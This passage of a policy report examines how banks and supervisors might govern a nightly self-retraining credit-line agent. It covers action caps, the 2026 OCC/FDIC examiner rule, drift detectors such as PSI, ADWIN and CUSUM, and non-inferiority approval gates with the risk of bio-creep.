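One night's results are therefore not enough to distinguish a real $30 gap from chance. Over 91 nights each group has 18,200 changes, and the standard error falls to about $3, so the gap is clear. But by then the agent has treated thousands of customers unequally, and retraining may have changed the size of the gap.

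When the gap between groups exceeds the limit, the program should suspend the agent and leave the correction to people. If the program adjusted individual decisions to even out the groups, the bank could violate US law, which forbids basing credit decisions on characteristics such as race or sex. The bank also needs some statistical judgment about which customers are similar, so the limit on actions starts to resemble model validation.

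None of these limits helps when the agent should act and doesn't. If layoffs make heavy card users riskier and the agent leaves their credit limits alone, it stays within every cap and total. The bank could reduce this risk by running the fallback's rule on missed payments even while the agent is working. That would cut the credit limits of customers who have already missed payments, but the agent would still have to recognise those who are about to.

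## The case for leaving the choice of controls to banks

Supervisors could require banks to approve every version of an agent, approve its update procedure in advance, or cap its actions. Some officials and trade groups would rather supervisors required none of these and let each bank choose controls that suit its systems.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, presented much of this case in an April 2026 speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. She said that supervisors had stretched the 2011 guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-changing technologies like AI may need a different approach. According to FindKnowDo's *Two Fed Views on AI*, she told a conference in July that regulators can make their expectations clear but banks have to choose when and how to innovate.

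### What a delayed update costs

While reviewers study a new version, the bank still applies the old one to customers, and the old one may already be wrong. In the layoffs example, the old card model predicts 360 defaults when 520 will occur, and the bank bases its decisions on the lower figure until the review ends.

A simple comparison shows when a review is worth the wait. Let q be the chance that an update is faulty, c the share of faults that reviewers catch, and L the loss from a fault they miss. Let d be the days of delay and g the daily gain from using the new version. Review pays if

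q × c × L > d × g

Suppose 2% of updates are faulty, reviewers catch 80% of the faults, and a missed fault costs $2 million. Reviewing an update then prevents an expected $32,000 in losses. If a fraud detector's update would prevent $30,000 of fraud a day, delaying it three weeks for review costs $630,000, far more than the review saves. If an update to the credit-line agent would save only $500 a day, the same delay costs $10,500, and the review is worth doing. A rule that required three weeks of review for both systems would therefore lose the bank money on the fraud detector.

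The weak point of this argument is that the bank supplies the numbers. It has to guess q and L for an agent whose outcomes are a year away, and the staff who want the update have a reason to guess low. The bank may also count only its own losses. If a faulty update costs customers another $3 million in declined cards and lost credit, the review is worth $80,000, but a bank that ignores those costs will still value it at $32,000. Banks may overestimate the gain from updating, too. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, retrained fraud detectors stayed less than 10% ahead of the fixed one.

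Banks also differ in size and in how they use AI. Bowman said in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that practices for large institutions with complex uses are not appropriate for smaller ones with simpler uses. A community bank with one purchased fraud model can hardly staff the review department that a national card issuer needs.

Rules written now might also soon be out of date. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators have signalled that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, though he adds that banks still have to confront the risks. The agencies left agents out of their April 2026 guidance, and by November the OCC had a framework for examining them. This shows that the subject was moving quickly, but also that a supervisor can produce a new text within seven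 months.

In a July speech, Bowman asked for a lighter touch on lower-risk uses of AI and for safeguards on higher-risk ones. In another speech that month, *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, she said that AI with a more direct effect on individual credit decisions presents "more substantial legal compliance challenges". Her argument is therefore weakest for a system like the credit-line agent.

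### The evidence that review has delayed useful models

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) made the most detailed complaint, in an October letter to the White House's science office. It wrote that the documentation and validation expected before a model's first use can cause "unwarranted delays" even for the lowest-risk AI. It said that independent review becomes more burdensome as the number of models grows, and asked the agencies to confirm that the lowest-risk models don't necessarily need it. Uncertainty about what examiners expect may also lead banks to postpone or avoid some uses of AI.

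The association did not name a model that review had delayed, or give figures for the length or cost of any delay. Its letter predates the April 2026 guidance, which dropped or softened several of the requirements the association had objected to. The association also called the 2011 guidance "an effective foundation" and wanted clarification instead of an overhaul.

The association's point about competition is stronger. An examiner may criticise a bank's model governance when no harm has occurred, whereas a nonbank lender would typically face scrutiny only for breaking the law. If heavy review slows banks down, customers may move to lenders whose models get even less checking. But the association's remedy was to apply the guidance to those lenders too, which is the opposite of leaving every firm to choose its own controls.

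### The August 2026 rule

Examiners can object to weak controls even without fixed requirements, but a new rule has narrowed their grounds for doing so. The OCC and the FDIC adopted the rule on August 27, 2026, and it took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join, but Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) reports that it has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

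OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out three levels of criticism:

| Level | What the examiner has to show | Consequence for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent conduct that is likely to cause material financial harm, or already has | Possible enforcement action, such as an order to stop |
| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause such harm in foreseeable conditions, or already has; or an actual violation of banking law | It must correct the problem |
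| Supervisory observation | A weakness in policies, practices, condition or operations | No required action |

For the upper two levels, a material risk of loss to the federal deposit insurance fund also counts. Financial harm means losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk.

The standard for an unsafe practice used to be broader than it is now, when the harm has to be likely. Some courts relied on a 1966 description by John Horne, a federal regulator, which required only that abnormal risk or loss be among the "possible consequences" of imprudent conduct. Under the current standard, the agencies declined to set a percentage for "likely" or a dollar figure for "material", and left both to examiners' judgment.

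A bank may ignore a supervisory observation. Examiners cannot ask for a plan to address it, track whether the bank acts on it, or turn it into a matter requiring attention just because the bank has ignored it for years. They can still use the facts behind it to support the bank's supervisory rating.

In an OCC news release (2026), Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould said he wants examiners to put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of "concerns related to policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". This ordering causes a problem for an agent that retrains. Its change plan, approval gate and version log all fall into the lower-priority category, but they are most of what an examiner can inspect in the first year, before anyone knows which customers have defaulted.

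### How the rule would apply to the credit-line agent

Suppose an examiner finds that a bank with $5 billion of capital lets the credit-line agent retrain every night and has never tested the update procedure. To issue a matter requiring attention, the examiner first has to show that this departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The agencies refused to publish a list of such standards and agreed with commenters that banks need not adopt best practices. Few banks run agents like this one, so a generally accepted standard for retraining them may not exist yet. The examiner would then have to argue from a more general principle, for instance that a prudent bank tests a system before letting it change customers' credit.

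The examiner also has to show that material harm is reasonably foreseeable. With the caps described earlier, a week's increases would cost the bank $2.8 million, or 0.06% of its capital, if a fifth of the customers defaulted. That would almost certainly not be material. Without caps, the agent could add $400 million in a night, and the bank would lose $80 million under the same assumptions, or 1.6% of its capital, which might be material. The rule may therefore encourage banks to limit what their agents can do, since the agencies said they would take compensating controls into account for cybersecurity gaps.

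An examiner can object to a bank's vulnerability to a downturn without proving that one is coming. The agencies wrote that in 2022 they could have treated a large rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable, so a bank's vulnerability to one could have justified a matter requiring attention. By analogy, an examiner could treat a wave of layoffs as foreseeable and object to an agent that would take a year to detect it. The threshold for a matter requiring attention also falls as a bank's risk rises, and at large, complex banks examiners may consider harm to a single business line.

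Harm to customers is harder for examiners to act on. If the agent gives customers in one region $30 less credit each time it changes itself, the bank's finances barely suffer, so the examiner can issue a matter requiring attention only if the bank has actually violated a law. The agencies count the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, as a banking law. But they will not issue matters requiring attention over federal consumer financial laws at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, where Congress assigned oversight of those laws to the CFPB. If a violation seems likely to occur in a future version of the agent, the examiner can offer only an observation, whatever the bank's size.

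The rule does not cover individuals. If a manager lowered a pass mark to let a faulty version through, the agencies would still apply their earlier standards to the manager's conduct.

### The case for keeping examiners strong

Opponents argue that examiners are most useful before harm is likely. In February 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, led other senators in asking the agencies to withdraw the proposed rule. They argued that it would force examiners to ignore unlikely but catastrophic risks and wait until harm was evident, according to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*. They cited the three largest bank failures of 2023 as a reason for caution in a Senate Banking Committee release (2026).

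This argument applies well to online retraining. A bad update is unlikely on any given night, and the delay before outcomes are known can hide its effects for a year. By the time an examiner can show losses, the agent may have made hundreds of thousands of decisions.

The agencies replied that the standard for a matter requiring attention is low enough to catch risks early and would have covered Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Some commenters had suggested that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies said this did not match their supervisory experience, but gave no data. The OCC acknowledged that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, though it considered a delay unlikely. It expects banks to save more than $100 million a year because they will receive fewer matters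 requiring attention of all kinds.

In October 2026 Warren called on the regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks. Her argument for acting early is even stronger for cyberattacks, which can do damage within hours, than for a slow drift in card limits.

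In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Federal agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, but the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. They enforce state consumer protection laws, which gives them reason to care about harm that doesn't affect a bank's capital.

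Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a position between the two sides. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that although the recent federal guidance stopped short of rules, examiners already have some tools to make sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. If he is right, supervisors can start examining agents without first settling on one required control. But the August rule limits what an examiner can make a bank do about a weakness, and observations that the bank may ignore give examiners little influence.

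Supervisors also need staff to use their tools. Bowman has cut supervision staff at the Federal Reserve and told supervisors to focus on core financial risks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Democrats demand Fed release info on bank supervision changes* (2026). The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that current and former staff had raised concerns about her leadership. Leaving the choice of controls to banks is easier to defend if examiners have time to notice bad choices.

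The American Action Forum welcomes the rule as a check on overreach by examiners but warns that the change may stay "largely theoretical" unless the culture among supervisors changes too.

### What examiners ask

Examiners have kept asking about AI despite the exclusion in April. According to PYMNTS, Reuters reported in June 2026 that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners wanted to know whether banks could shut their AI systems down and whether a system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits. They also asked about contingency plans and the standards of vendors and their subcontractors. The regulators were asking only to improve their own understanding.

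By October, regulators' questions to banks included whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they used technology developed in China. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter and reports that three top US regulators were involved. A bank could answer most of these questions without explaining how often an agent retrains or who approves each version, so they fit an approach based on limiting what agents can do better than one based on validation.

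In September, the state supervisors' umbrella group published a guide to inspecting AI, with questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the guide could reach many institutions that the OCC's framework does not.

### Evidence that would decide between them

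Neither side has shown how lighter or heavier review affects losses or customers. A simple comparison of banks could mislead, because banks with riskier models may also review them more heavily, which would make review look harmful.

A bank could get a cleaner answer by dividing its accounts at random. Suppose the credit-line agent manages 200,000 accounts with nightly updates, and a version that reviewers approve each quarter manages the other 200,000. If about 3% of customers default in a year, the standard error of the difference between the two default rates is

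√(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200,000) ≈ 0.05 percentage points

A gap of 0.11 points or more would probably be real. A recession would hit both groups, so it would distort the comparison less than an ordinary back-test. The bank would also need to compare profits, declined cards, complaints and the treatment of different customer groups, because the version with fewer defaults might be refusing credit to people who would have repaid.

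Such a trial would provide little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose 50 banks review lightly and each has a 2% chance a year of a serious failure, while 50 others review heavily and halve that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of failures is ten in the first group and five in the second. The standard deviation of the difference is about √15, or 3.9, so a gap of five could easily be due to chance.

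Data on near misses would give an answer sooner. Banks could record how many updates their reviewers or approval gates rejected, how many of those would have done harm, how long each review took and how much worse the old version performed during the review. These records would replace the guesses for q, c, d and g with measurements. The agencies could ask for them in the request for information on AI they announced in April.

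## Can monitoring detect drift in time?

A bank has to notice when a retraining agent stops working well, however it governs the agent. If the bank approves every version, it needs to know when the approved version has become outdated. If it uses a change plan, it needs an alarm that halts the updates, and if it uses caps, it needs an alarm that suspends the agent. If it chooses its own controls, it needs evidence that they work.

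Checks on a model's inputs are immediate but miss pure concept drift, while checks on its errors have to wait for outcomes.

### The population stability index

The most widely used input check in credit scoring is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank sorts customers into bins, for example by income or by score. For each bin, e is the share of customers when developers built the model and a is the share now:

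PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

No term in the population stability index can be negative, so shifts in different bins cannot cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule of thumb. An index below 0.1 means the population has not changed substantially, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one.

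Take the bank whose 10,000 card customers include 20% heavy users. If that share doubles to 40%, the index is

(0.4 − 0.2) ln(0.4/0.2) + (0.6 − 0.8) ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.139 + 0.058 ≈ 0.196

That counts as a small change, and the score is still right for every customer.

Now suppose the mix stays the same but default risk doubles, from 10% to 20% for heavy users and from 2% to 4% for the others. Expected defaults rise from 360 to 720, and the index is

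(0.2 − 0.2) ln(0.2/0.2) + (0.8 − 0.8) ln(0.8/0.8) = 0

Sorting customers by score gives the same result, because the model still gives the same customers the same scores. The index can therefore rise when the model is fine and stay at zero when the model predicts only half of the defaults.

The thresholds also stay the same regardless of the number of customers. If nothing has changed, the index for m customers in k bins averages about (k − 1)/m. For 100 customers in ten bins that is 0.09, so chance alone will push it over 0.1 more than a third of the time. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, flag trivial changes when there are many customers. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects stability even though no lender would care about the change.

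An input can also shift while the customers stay the same. If a new lender checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, a model that counts recent enquiries will rate them all as riskier.

Like a reference version, the expected share e in the population stability index has to stay fixed. If the share of heavy users rises by 0.1 percentage points a night, the index stays below 0.00001 when each night is compared with the one before, but it reaches 0.196 after 200 nights when compared with the original mix.

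### How error-based detectors work

Many error-based detectors use a list of results, with 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) describes the algorithm as repeatedly testing whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part that differ significantly. If it can, ADWIN reports drift and discards the older part. Otherwise the window grows, which makes smaller changes detectable. Small changes still take many cases to detect, since halving the rise in the error rate roughly quadruples the number needed.

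A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence instead. After each result it calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − p − d)

Here e(t) is the latest result, p is the normal error rate and d is a small allowance for harmless variation. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

Suppose a fraud detector is normally wrong 5% of the time and d is 0.01. Each right answer lowers S by 0.06, though never below zero, and each wrong one raises it by 0.94. On average, the results pull S down by 0.01 per case, so it mostly stays low. If the error rate jumps to 15%, S rises by an average of 0.09 per case. With a threshold of 25, the alarm comes after about 280 cases (25 ÷ 0.09).

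Doubling the threshold to 50 would double the wait to about 560 cases. It would also make false alarms much rarer, because the average time between them grows exponentially with the threshold, as *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) explains. For large jumps in the error rate, that is worth the longer wait. But if the error rate rises only from 5% to 7%, S grows by 0.01 per case and needs about 5,000 cases to reach 50.

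### What the benchmarks found

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested detectors ten times on each of four kinds of artificial stream. Two kinds contained concept drift, one contained only input drift, and one contained no drift. Each stream had 20,000 cases, and any change came halfway through. The Page-Hinkley test in the table is a form of CUSUM, and D3 uses only the inputs.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay in cases |
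|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on the harder of the two concept-drift streams | 56 to 5,320 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90 to 690 |
| D3 | 0% | All concept drift | 1,000 |
| Oda's detector | 0% | None | 500 to 1,650 |

Oda's detector estimates input drift and concept drift separately. It had no false alarms in 40 runs, though its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. When Oda adjusted the older detectors to give no false alarms on stable data, Page-Hinkley missed every change on the harder stream and ADWIN missed 60%.

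*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten drift detectors on 16 datasets, using nine configurations of the model whose errors the detectors monitored. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked highest for finding drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but responded slowly.

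The model being monitored also made a large difference. In a preliminary test on gradual drift, a detector called DDM went about 238,000 cases between false alarms with one model and about 1,400 with another. A bank that tunes its detector on an agent in January therefore can't assume the false alarm rate will be the same in June if the agent has retrained itself since.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* is closer to real conditions, because it injects changes into seven real datasets. The researchers tuned each of 14 detectors on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. They scored detectors by F1, which here combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of drifts caught. In one test, they abruptly gave a class of cases a different label, a form of concept drift. SEED did best but scored only 0.37, while ADWIN scored 0.16 and Page-Hinkley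 0.09. A detector that used only inputs scored 0.98 when the researchers scrambled the inputs and 0 when they changed the labels. Another detector caught almost every change, but over 90% of its alarms were false.

Page-Hinkley was among the worst detectors in this benchmark but performed respectably in the other two. The ranking evidently depends on the data, the settings and the monitored model, so a bank would have to test detectors on its own portfolio.

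### When the model adapts before the alarm

Online retraining creates another problem. A model that learns quickly from its errors may stop making them before the evidence reaches the threshold.

Minato and colleagues paired a self-updating forest of decision trees with a CUSUM monitor. With a threshold of 25, the monitor detected 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points. The forest adapted faster to the larger change, so the monitor accumulated less evidence of it. On simulated financial series, Page-Hinkley detected 932 of 1,080 changes when it monitored a simpler tree with no mechanism for handling drift, but none when it monitored the self-updating forest. ADWIN, which compares averages instead of adding up evidence, detected 1,063 with the forest.

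A missed alarm may still matter after the model has recovered, because the bank does not find out that its agent has learned a new relation between inputs and outcomes. Reviewers would want to check that relation, even though customers may well be better off.

One remedy is to monitor a model that adapts less. When Minato and colleagues switched off the forest's drift handling, the Page-Hinkley test detected 913 of the 1,080 changes. A bank could go further by permanently running its reference version in parallel and monitoring that version's errors.

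The researchers also tried data on bank account fraud, where no combination of model and detector had an F1 score above 0.11. The changes in that data hardly affected the error rate, so an error-based detector had little to detect.

The credit-line agent avoids adapting too fast only because its labels arrive late. What it learns now cannot remove the errors in last year's decisions.

### A year's wait for the credit-line agent

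Most of these tests assume that the bank learns each outcome immediately. Oda also tried delaying outcomes by 1,000 and then 2,000 cases. Without a delay, the detector found concept drift 1,300 cases after the change. With the delays, it took 2,300 and 3,300 cases, so each delay increased the detection time by its own length. The delays did not affect the detection of input drift.

Suppose the bank follows a group of 10,000 accounts from each month's decisions and expects 3% of them to default within a year. That is 300 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 17. A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm above

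300 + 1.645 × 17.1 ≈ 328

If the true rate has risen to 3.5%, the expected count is 350, with a standard deviation of about 18.4, and the count exceeds 328 about 88% of the time. That is a good test, but the result for January's group isn't available until the following January. By then the agent has retrained about 365 times and, at 2,000 a night, made about 730,000 changes to limits.

Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level also have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong. Testing at the 1% level lowers that chance to 11% but detects the rise only 71% of the time. If the bank waits one more month and combines two groups, the 1% test detects the rise 95% of the time. Better statistics cannot shorten the twelve-month wait, but an extra month adds little to it, so the bank might as well use the more reliable test.

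The test is much weaker for small groups of customers. With 1,000 accounts in one region, the 5% test detects the same rise only about a quarter of the time. All these figures assume that customers default independently, so the test would perform worse in practice.

### Early signals and what they miss

The bank can check after six months, instead of a full year, by comparing defaults so far with those of earlier groups at the same age. If 40% of the year's defaults normally occur by then, it expects 120 defaults, or 140 if risk has risen as above. The 5% test then detects the rise about 57% of the time.

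The definition of default limits how early a count of defaults can start. According to *PDx* (2025), a common definition in digital lending is a payment 90 days overdue within 12 months of the loan. No borrower can meet that definition in the first three months.

A bank can see missed first payments within weeks. They are a useful signal when customers get into trouble immediately, for instance because the agent has raised limits for people who were already struggling. They are less useful for spotting customers who keep making the minimum payment with borrowed money and default in month nine.

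The link between an early signal and default can drift as well. Suppose 5% of customers miss an early payment and 30% of those later default. They account for 1.5 points of the 3% default rate. If layoffs make it harder for these customers to catch up and 40% of them default, the overall rate rises to 3.5%, but the early signal stays at 5%.

Another option is to compare the agent with a second model. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a credit card examination manual written in 2007, recommends such benchmarking because it gives results sooner than back-testing. It also warns that a difference between two models does not necessarily mean the bank's own model is wrong. If both models learned from the same past borrowers, they may miss the same change.

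A bank that monitors only its model's overall error rate may miss concept drift, even when it has complete outcomes. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) includes a simulation in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the expected error rate does not. This can happen when a model becomes worse for some customers and better for others. The study proposes a different kind of monitor and tries it on real credit data from before the 2008 financial crisis, with the aim of detecting drift before December 2007. The outcome in that data was default within nine months of opening an account, so a lender working in real time that December would have had complete outcomes only for accounts opened by about March.

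### What happened in the pandemic

The pandemic tested these methods severely, because unemployment jumped within weeks while governments supported people's incomes. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets, and around 35% of them said their machine learning models had performed worse because of the pandemic (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*).

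The survey distinguished only small effects from large ones, so it does not show how much accuracy the banks lost or how quickly they noticed. It also took place five months into the pandemic, before any bank could have had 12-month outcomes for decisions made during it. The banks were presumably judging by models whose outcomes arrive sooner, or by early signs. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation, but checking more often helps only if new outcomes have arrived since the last check.

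Many credit models predicted too many defaults during the pandemic. deRitis (2020), in *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*, reports that the jump in unemployment led to forecasts of a surge in defaults that had not come by August. *Credit card loss forecasting* (2024) reports that US banks' models of card losses generally performed poorly in the pandemic, with large errors at many banks in 2020. Sugandhita (2022) found that mortgage default models performed substantially worse on data from that year, and that adding economic indicators helped only slightly.

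*When Monitoring Should Trigger Validation*, by Belfanti, an engineer at the software company MathWorks, shows how monitoring might catch such an error. Its example uses simulated mortgage data and a model that relied on the unemployment rate. Over the 12 months to April 2020, predicted default risk was three to four times the actual rate, largely because of April. The stability index showed a moderate shift in almost every month. Together, these results were enough to send the model to validators in May. That was quick, but the error was very large and the example compared predictions with defaults month by month, which the credit-line agent's 12-month forecasts do not allow.

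Payment relief also changed the meaning of the early signals, because when a lender lets customers skip payments, a low count of missed payments is weak evidence that they can afford their debts. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) found default rates of 0.68% for loans made in 2020 and 1.00% for those made in 2021, compared with 0.83% to 0.89% for the 2015–2016 loans used to develop the model. Codes for forbearance and similar relief appeared in the input data for 7.2% of loans made in early 2020, but for only about 0.5% by 2021.

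### Learning from an abnormal year

Retraining is a sensible response to lasting concept drift. It raised accuracy from 60% to 86% on one of Oda's streams. Where only the inputs had changed, it used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

Retraining can make a model worse if the change is temporary. Suppose government support halves heavy users' default rate from 10% to 5% between April 2020 and March 2021. The credit-line agent gets complete outcomes for its April 2020 decisions in April 2021, just after the support ends. It then starts to rate heavy users as safer and raises their limits. If its estimate falls all the way to 5%, it will predict 100 defaults among 2,000 heavy users, whereas an agent not retrained since 2019 would correctly predict 200.

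The FDIC manual advises that a small and probably brief change in behaviour may not justify changing the model. In April 2020, however, nobody knew how long the disruption would last.

Researchers have dealt with the abnormal data in different ways. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024), a study of models that predict evictions, left 2020 out of the training data because of the pandemic and eviction bans. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that many lenders replaced their advanced credit scores with simple decision trees based on credit bureau scores. The study's own models were at first worst at ranking borrowers by risk during the pandemic. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as loan age and economic conditions at the time, they could train on the period without making the ranking worse.

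In each case, people recognised that the period was abnormal and decided how to respond. An agent that retrains every night would need a rule written in advance, or someone with the authority to stop the updates. Nobody seems to have published results for a credit model that retrained itself nightly through 2020, so any estimate of the damage is a guess.

### Label delay and update interval

To judge whether monitoring can work for a given use, a bank can start by dividing the label delay by the time between updates. The result is roughly the number of versions the bank releases before it knows how well the first one performed. The fraud detector below is a hypothetical example.

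| System | Label delay | Time between updates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's coding agent, Composer | Under an hour for most tasks | 5 hours at the fastest | Below 0.2 |
| Card model refitted yearly | 12 months | 12 months | 1 |
| Fraud detector | 30 days | 1 day | 30 |
| Credit-line agent | 12 months | 1 day | 365 |

When the ratio is well below 1, developers can judge a version by its results before they replace it. At a ratio of 30 they can't, but they can still find a fault in the update procedure within weeks. At a ratio of 365, outcomes are useful mainly for judging how the procedure performed a year ago.

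A low ratio does not ensure that the bank will detect drift in time. If the bank retrained the credit-line agent once a year, the ratio would fall to 1, but the bank would not learn of a rise in default risk any sooner. The bank also has to consider the total wait (the label delay plus the time needed to collect enough cases) and how much harm the agent could do in that time.

A bank could measure how long its monitor takes to detect drift by replaying a period that contains a known break, such as 2007–2009 or 2020. It would give the monitor each outcome only on the day it would have arrived, then count the decisions made before the first alarm and the false alarms in quiet years. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* cannot provide these figures because it supplies every label at once and shuffles the data, which removes seasons and trends.

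The bank will probably need about 13 months to detect drift in the credit-line agent, whichever detector it chooses, unless an early signal happens to pick up the change. At the maximum of $14 million a week, the agent could add almost $800 million of credit in that time. The bank should therefore set its caps low enough that it could withstand 13 months of undetected drift, not just the seven days between a credit officer's reviews.

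## Can automatic tests approve update after update?

Approving an update procedure in advance works only if the approval gate keeps harmful versions out. A gate that works well on any one night may still let many harmful versions through in a year, and monitoring the credit-line agent would take about 13 months to reveal them.

### What a non-inferiority test shows

A bank wants to know that each nightly version isn't noticeably worse than the last, even if it is no better. In a non-inferiority test, the bank chooses a margin, the largest loss of accuracy it will accept, and approves the new version only if the data rule out a larger loss.

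The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of accuracy for credit models. It is the chance that the model rated a random customer who defaulted as riskier than a random customer who did not. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that rates every customer who defaulted as riskier than every customer who did not scores 1.

Say the margin is 0.001 and the new version's AUC comes out 0.0002 below the old one's, with a standard error of 0.0004. The lower end of the one-sided 95% range for the difference is

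−0.0002 − 1.645 × 0.0004 ≈ −0.0009

This is above −0.001, so the version passes. A version that really loses the full 0.001 would pass 5% of the time.

An update can also pass because the test is too insensitive to detect a difference. *Through the looking glass*, an explainer on drug trials, warns that a trial unable to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one may find no difference and so seem to show non-inferiority. A bank could make this mistake by testing an update only on customers with long, clean records, for whom almost any two versions of the model agree.

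### How losses build up

Passing the test once limits the loss from only one update. If each version is compared only with the one before it and loses 0.001, thirty updates lower the AUC from 0.80 to 0.77. A more precise test doesn't stop small losses from adding up. With a standard error of 0.0001, a version that loses 0.0005 passes almost every time, and sixty such updates also lower the AUC by 0.03.

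Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, explains that when one trial finds drug B non-inferior to drug A and the next finds drug C non-inferior to drug B, small losses go unnoticed because the later trials never return to the original evidence.

Chance errors add up as well. If all 365 candidates in a year are harmful and each has a 5% chance of passing, the bank can expect

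365 × 0.05 ≈ 18

harmful versions to go live. The chance of at least one passes 50% by the fourteenth candidate. Few update procedures would be that bad, but if only one candidate in ten is harmful, about two a year still get through. Their effects can outlast the night, because each new version starts from the previous one.

### The bio-creep study

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model and a fixed policy that decides whether to approve each one. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other.

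The study compared six approval policies. Blind approves every update, and Fixed keeps the first version forever. Reset tests each candidate against the last approved version, while Baseline tests it against the first. Fixed makes no bad approvals because it never approves an update, but the other three don't limit the rate of bad approvals over time.

The BAC (bad approval count) policy tests a candidate against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Each candidate's tests use up part of an error budget, and that part becomes available again after a set number of time points, here 15. BABR works similarly but also gains extra budget whenever a version proves strictly better than the previous benchmark.

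Under BAC, a bad version is approved only if it passes a test it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the share of the budget the policy gave that test. The shares in any window add up to at most 0.2, so the expected number of bad approvals in a window is also at most 0.2, however the manufacturer chooses its candidates. With nightly updates and the same settings, BAC would still allow about five bad approvals a year. BABR limits bad approvals relative to the number of new benchmarks. The proofs for both policies assume that the patient population stays the same.

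The table gives specificity, averaged over 50 runs of each simulation. Except with growing data, sensitivity was nearly identical.

| Policy | Candidates slowly decline (final) | Candidates rise and fall (final) | Candidates train on growing data (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No better than guessing | 0.712 | 0.928 |
| Reset | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.879 |
| Baseline | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.884 |
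| BAC | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.858 |
| BABR | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.858 |
| Fixed | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.688 |

In the decline simulation, each candidate lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other. The measure that fell alternated from one candidate to the next. Each change looked acceptable, but after approving about nine of them, Reset ended roughly 0.07 lower on both measures.

When candidates' performance rose and fell, Reset did best and Baseline did badly. Once the models had improved, a candidate could be much worse than the version in use and still beat the first one, so Baseline kept approving worse versions. Caution lowered the average in the growing-data column, where most updates were improvements and approving everything did best. In a fourth simulation, where every candidate was 4 percentage points better than the version in use, Blind averaged 0.790 and BAC 0.753.

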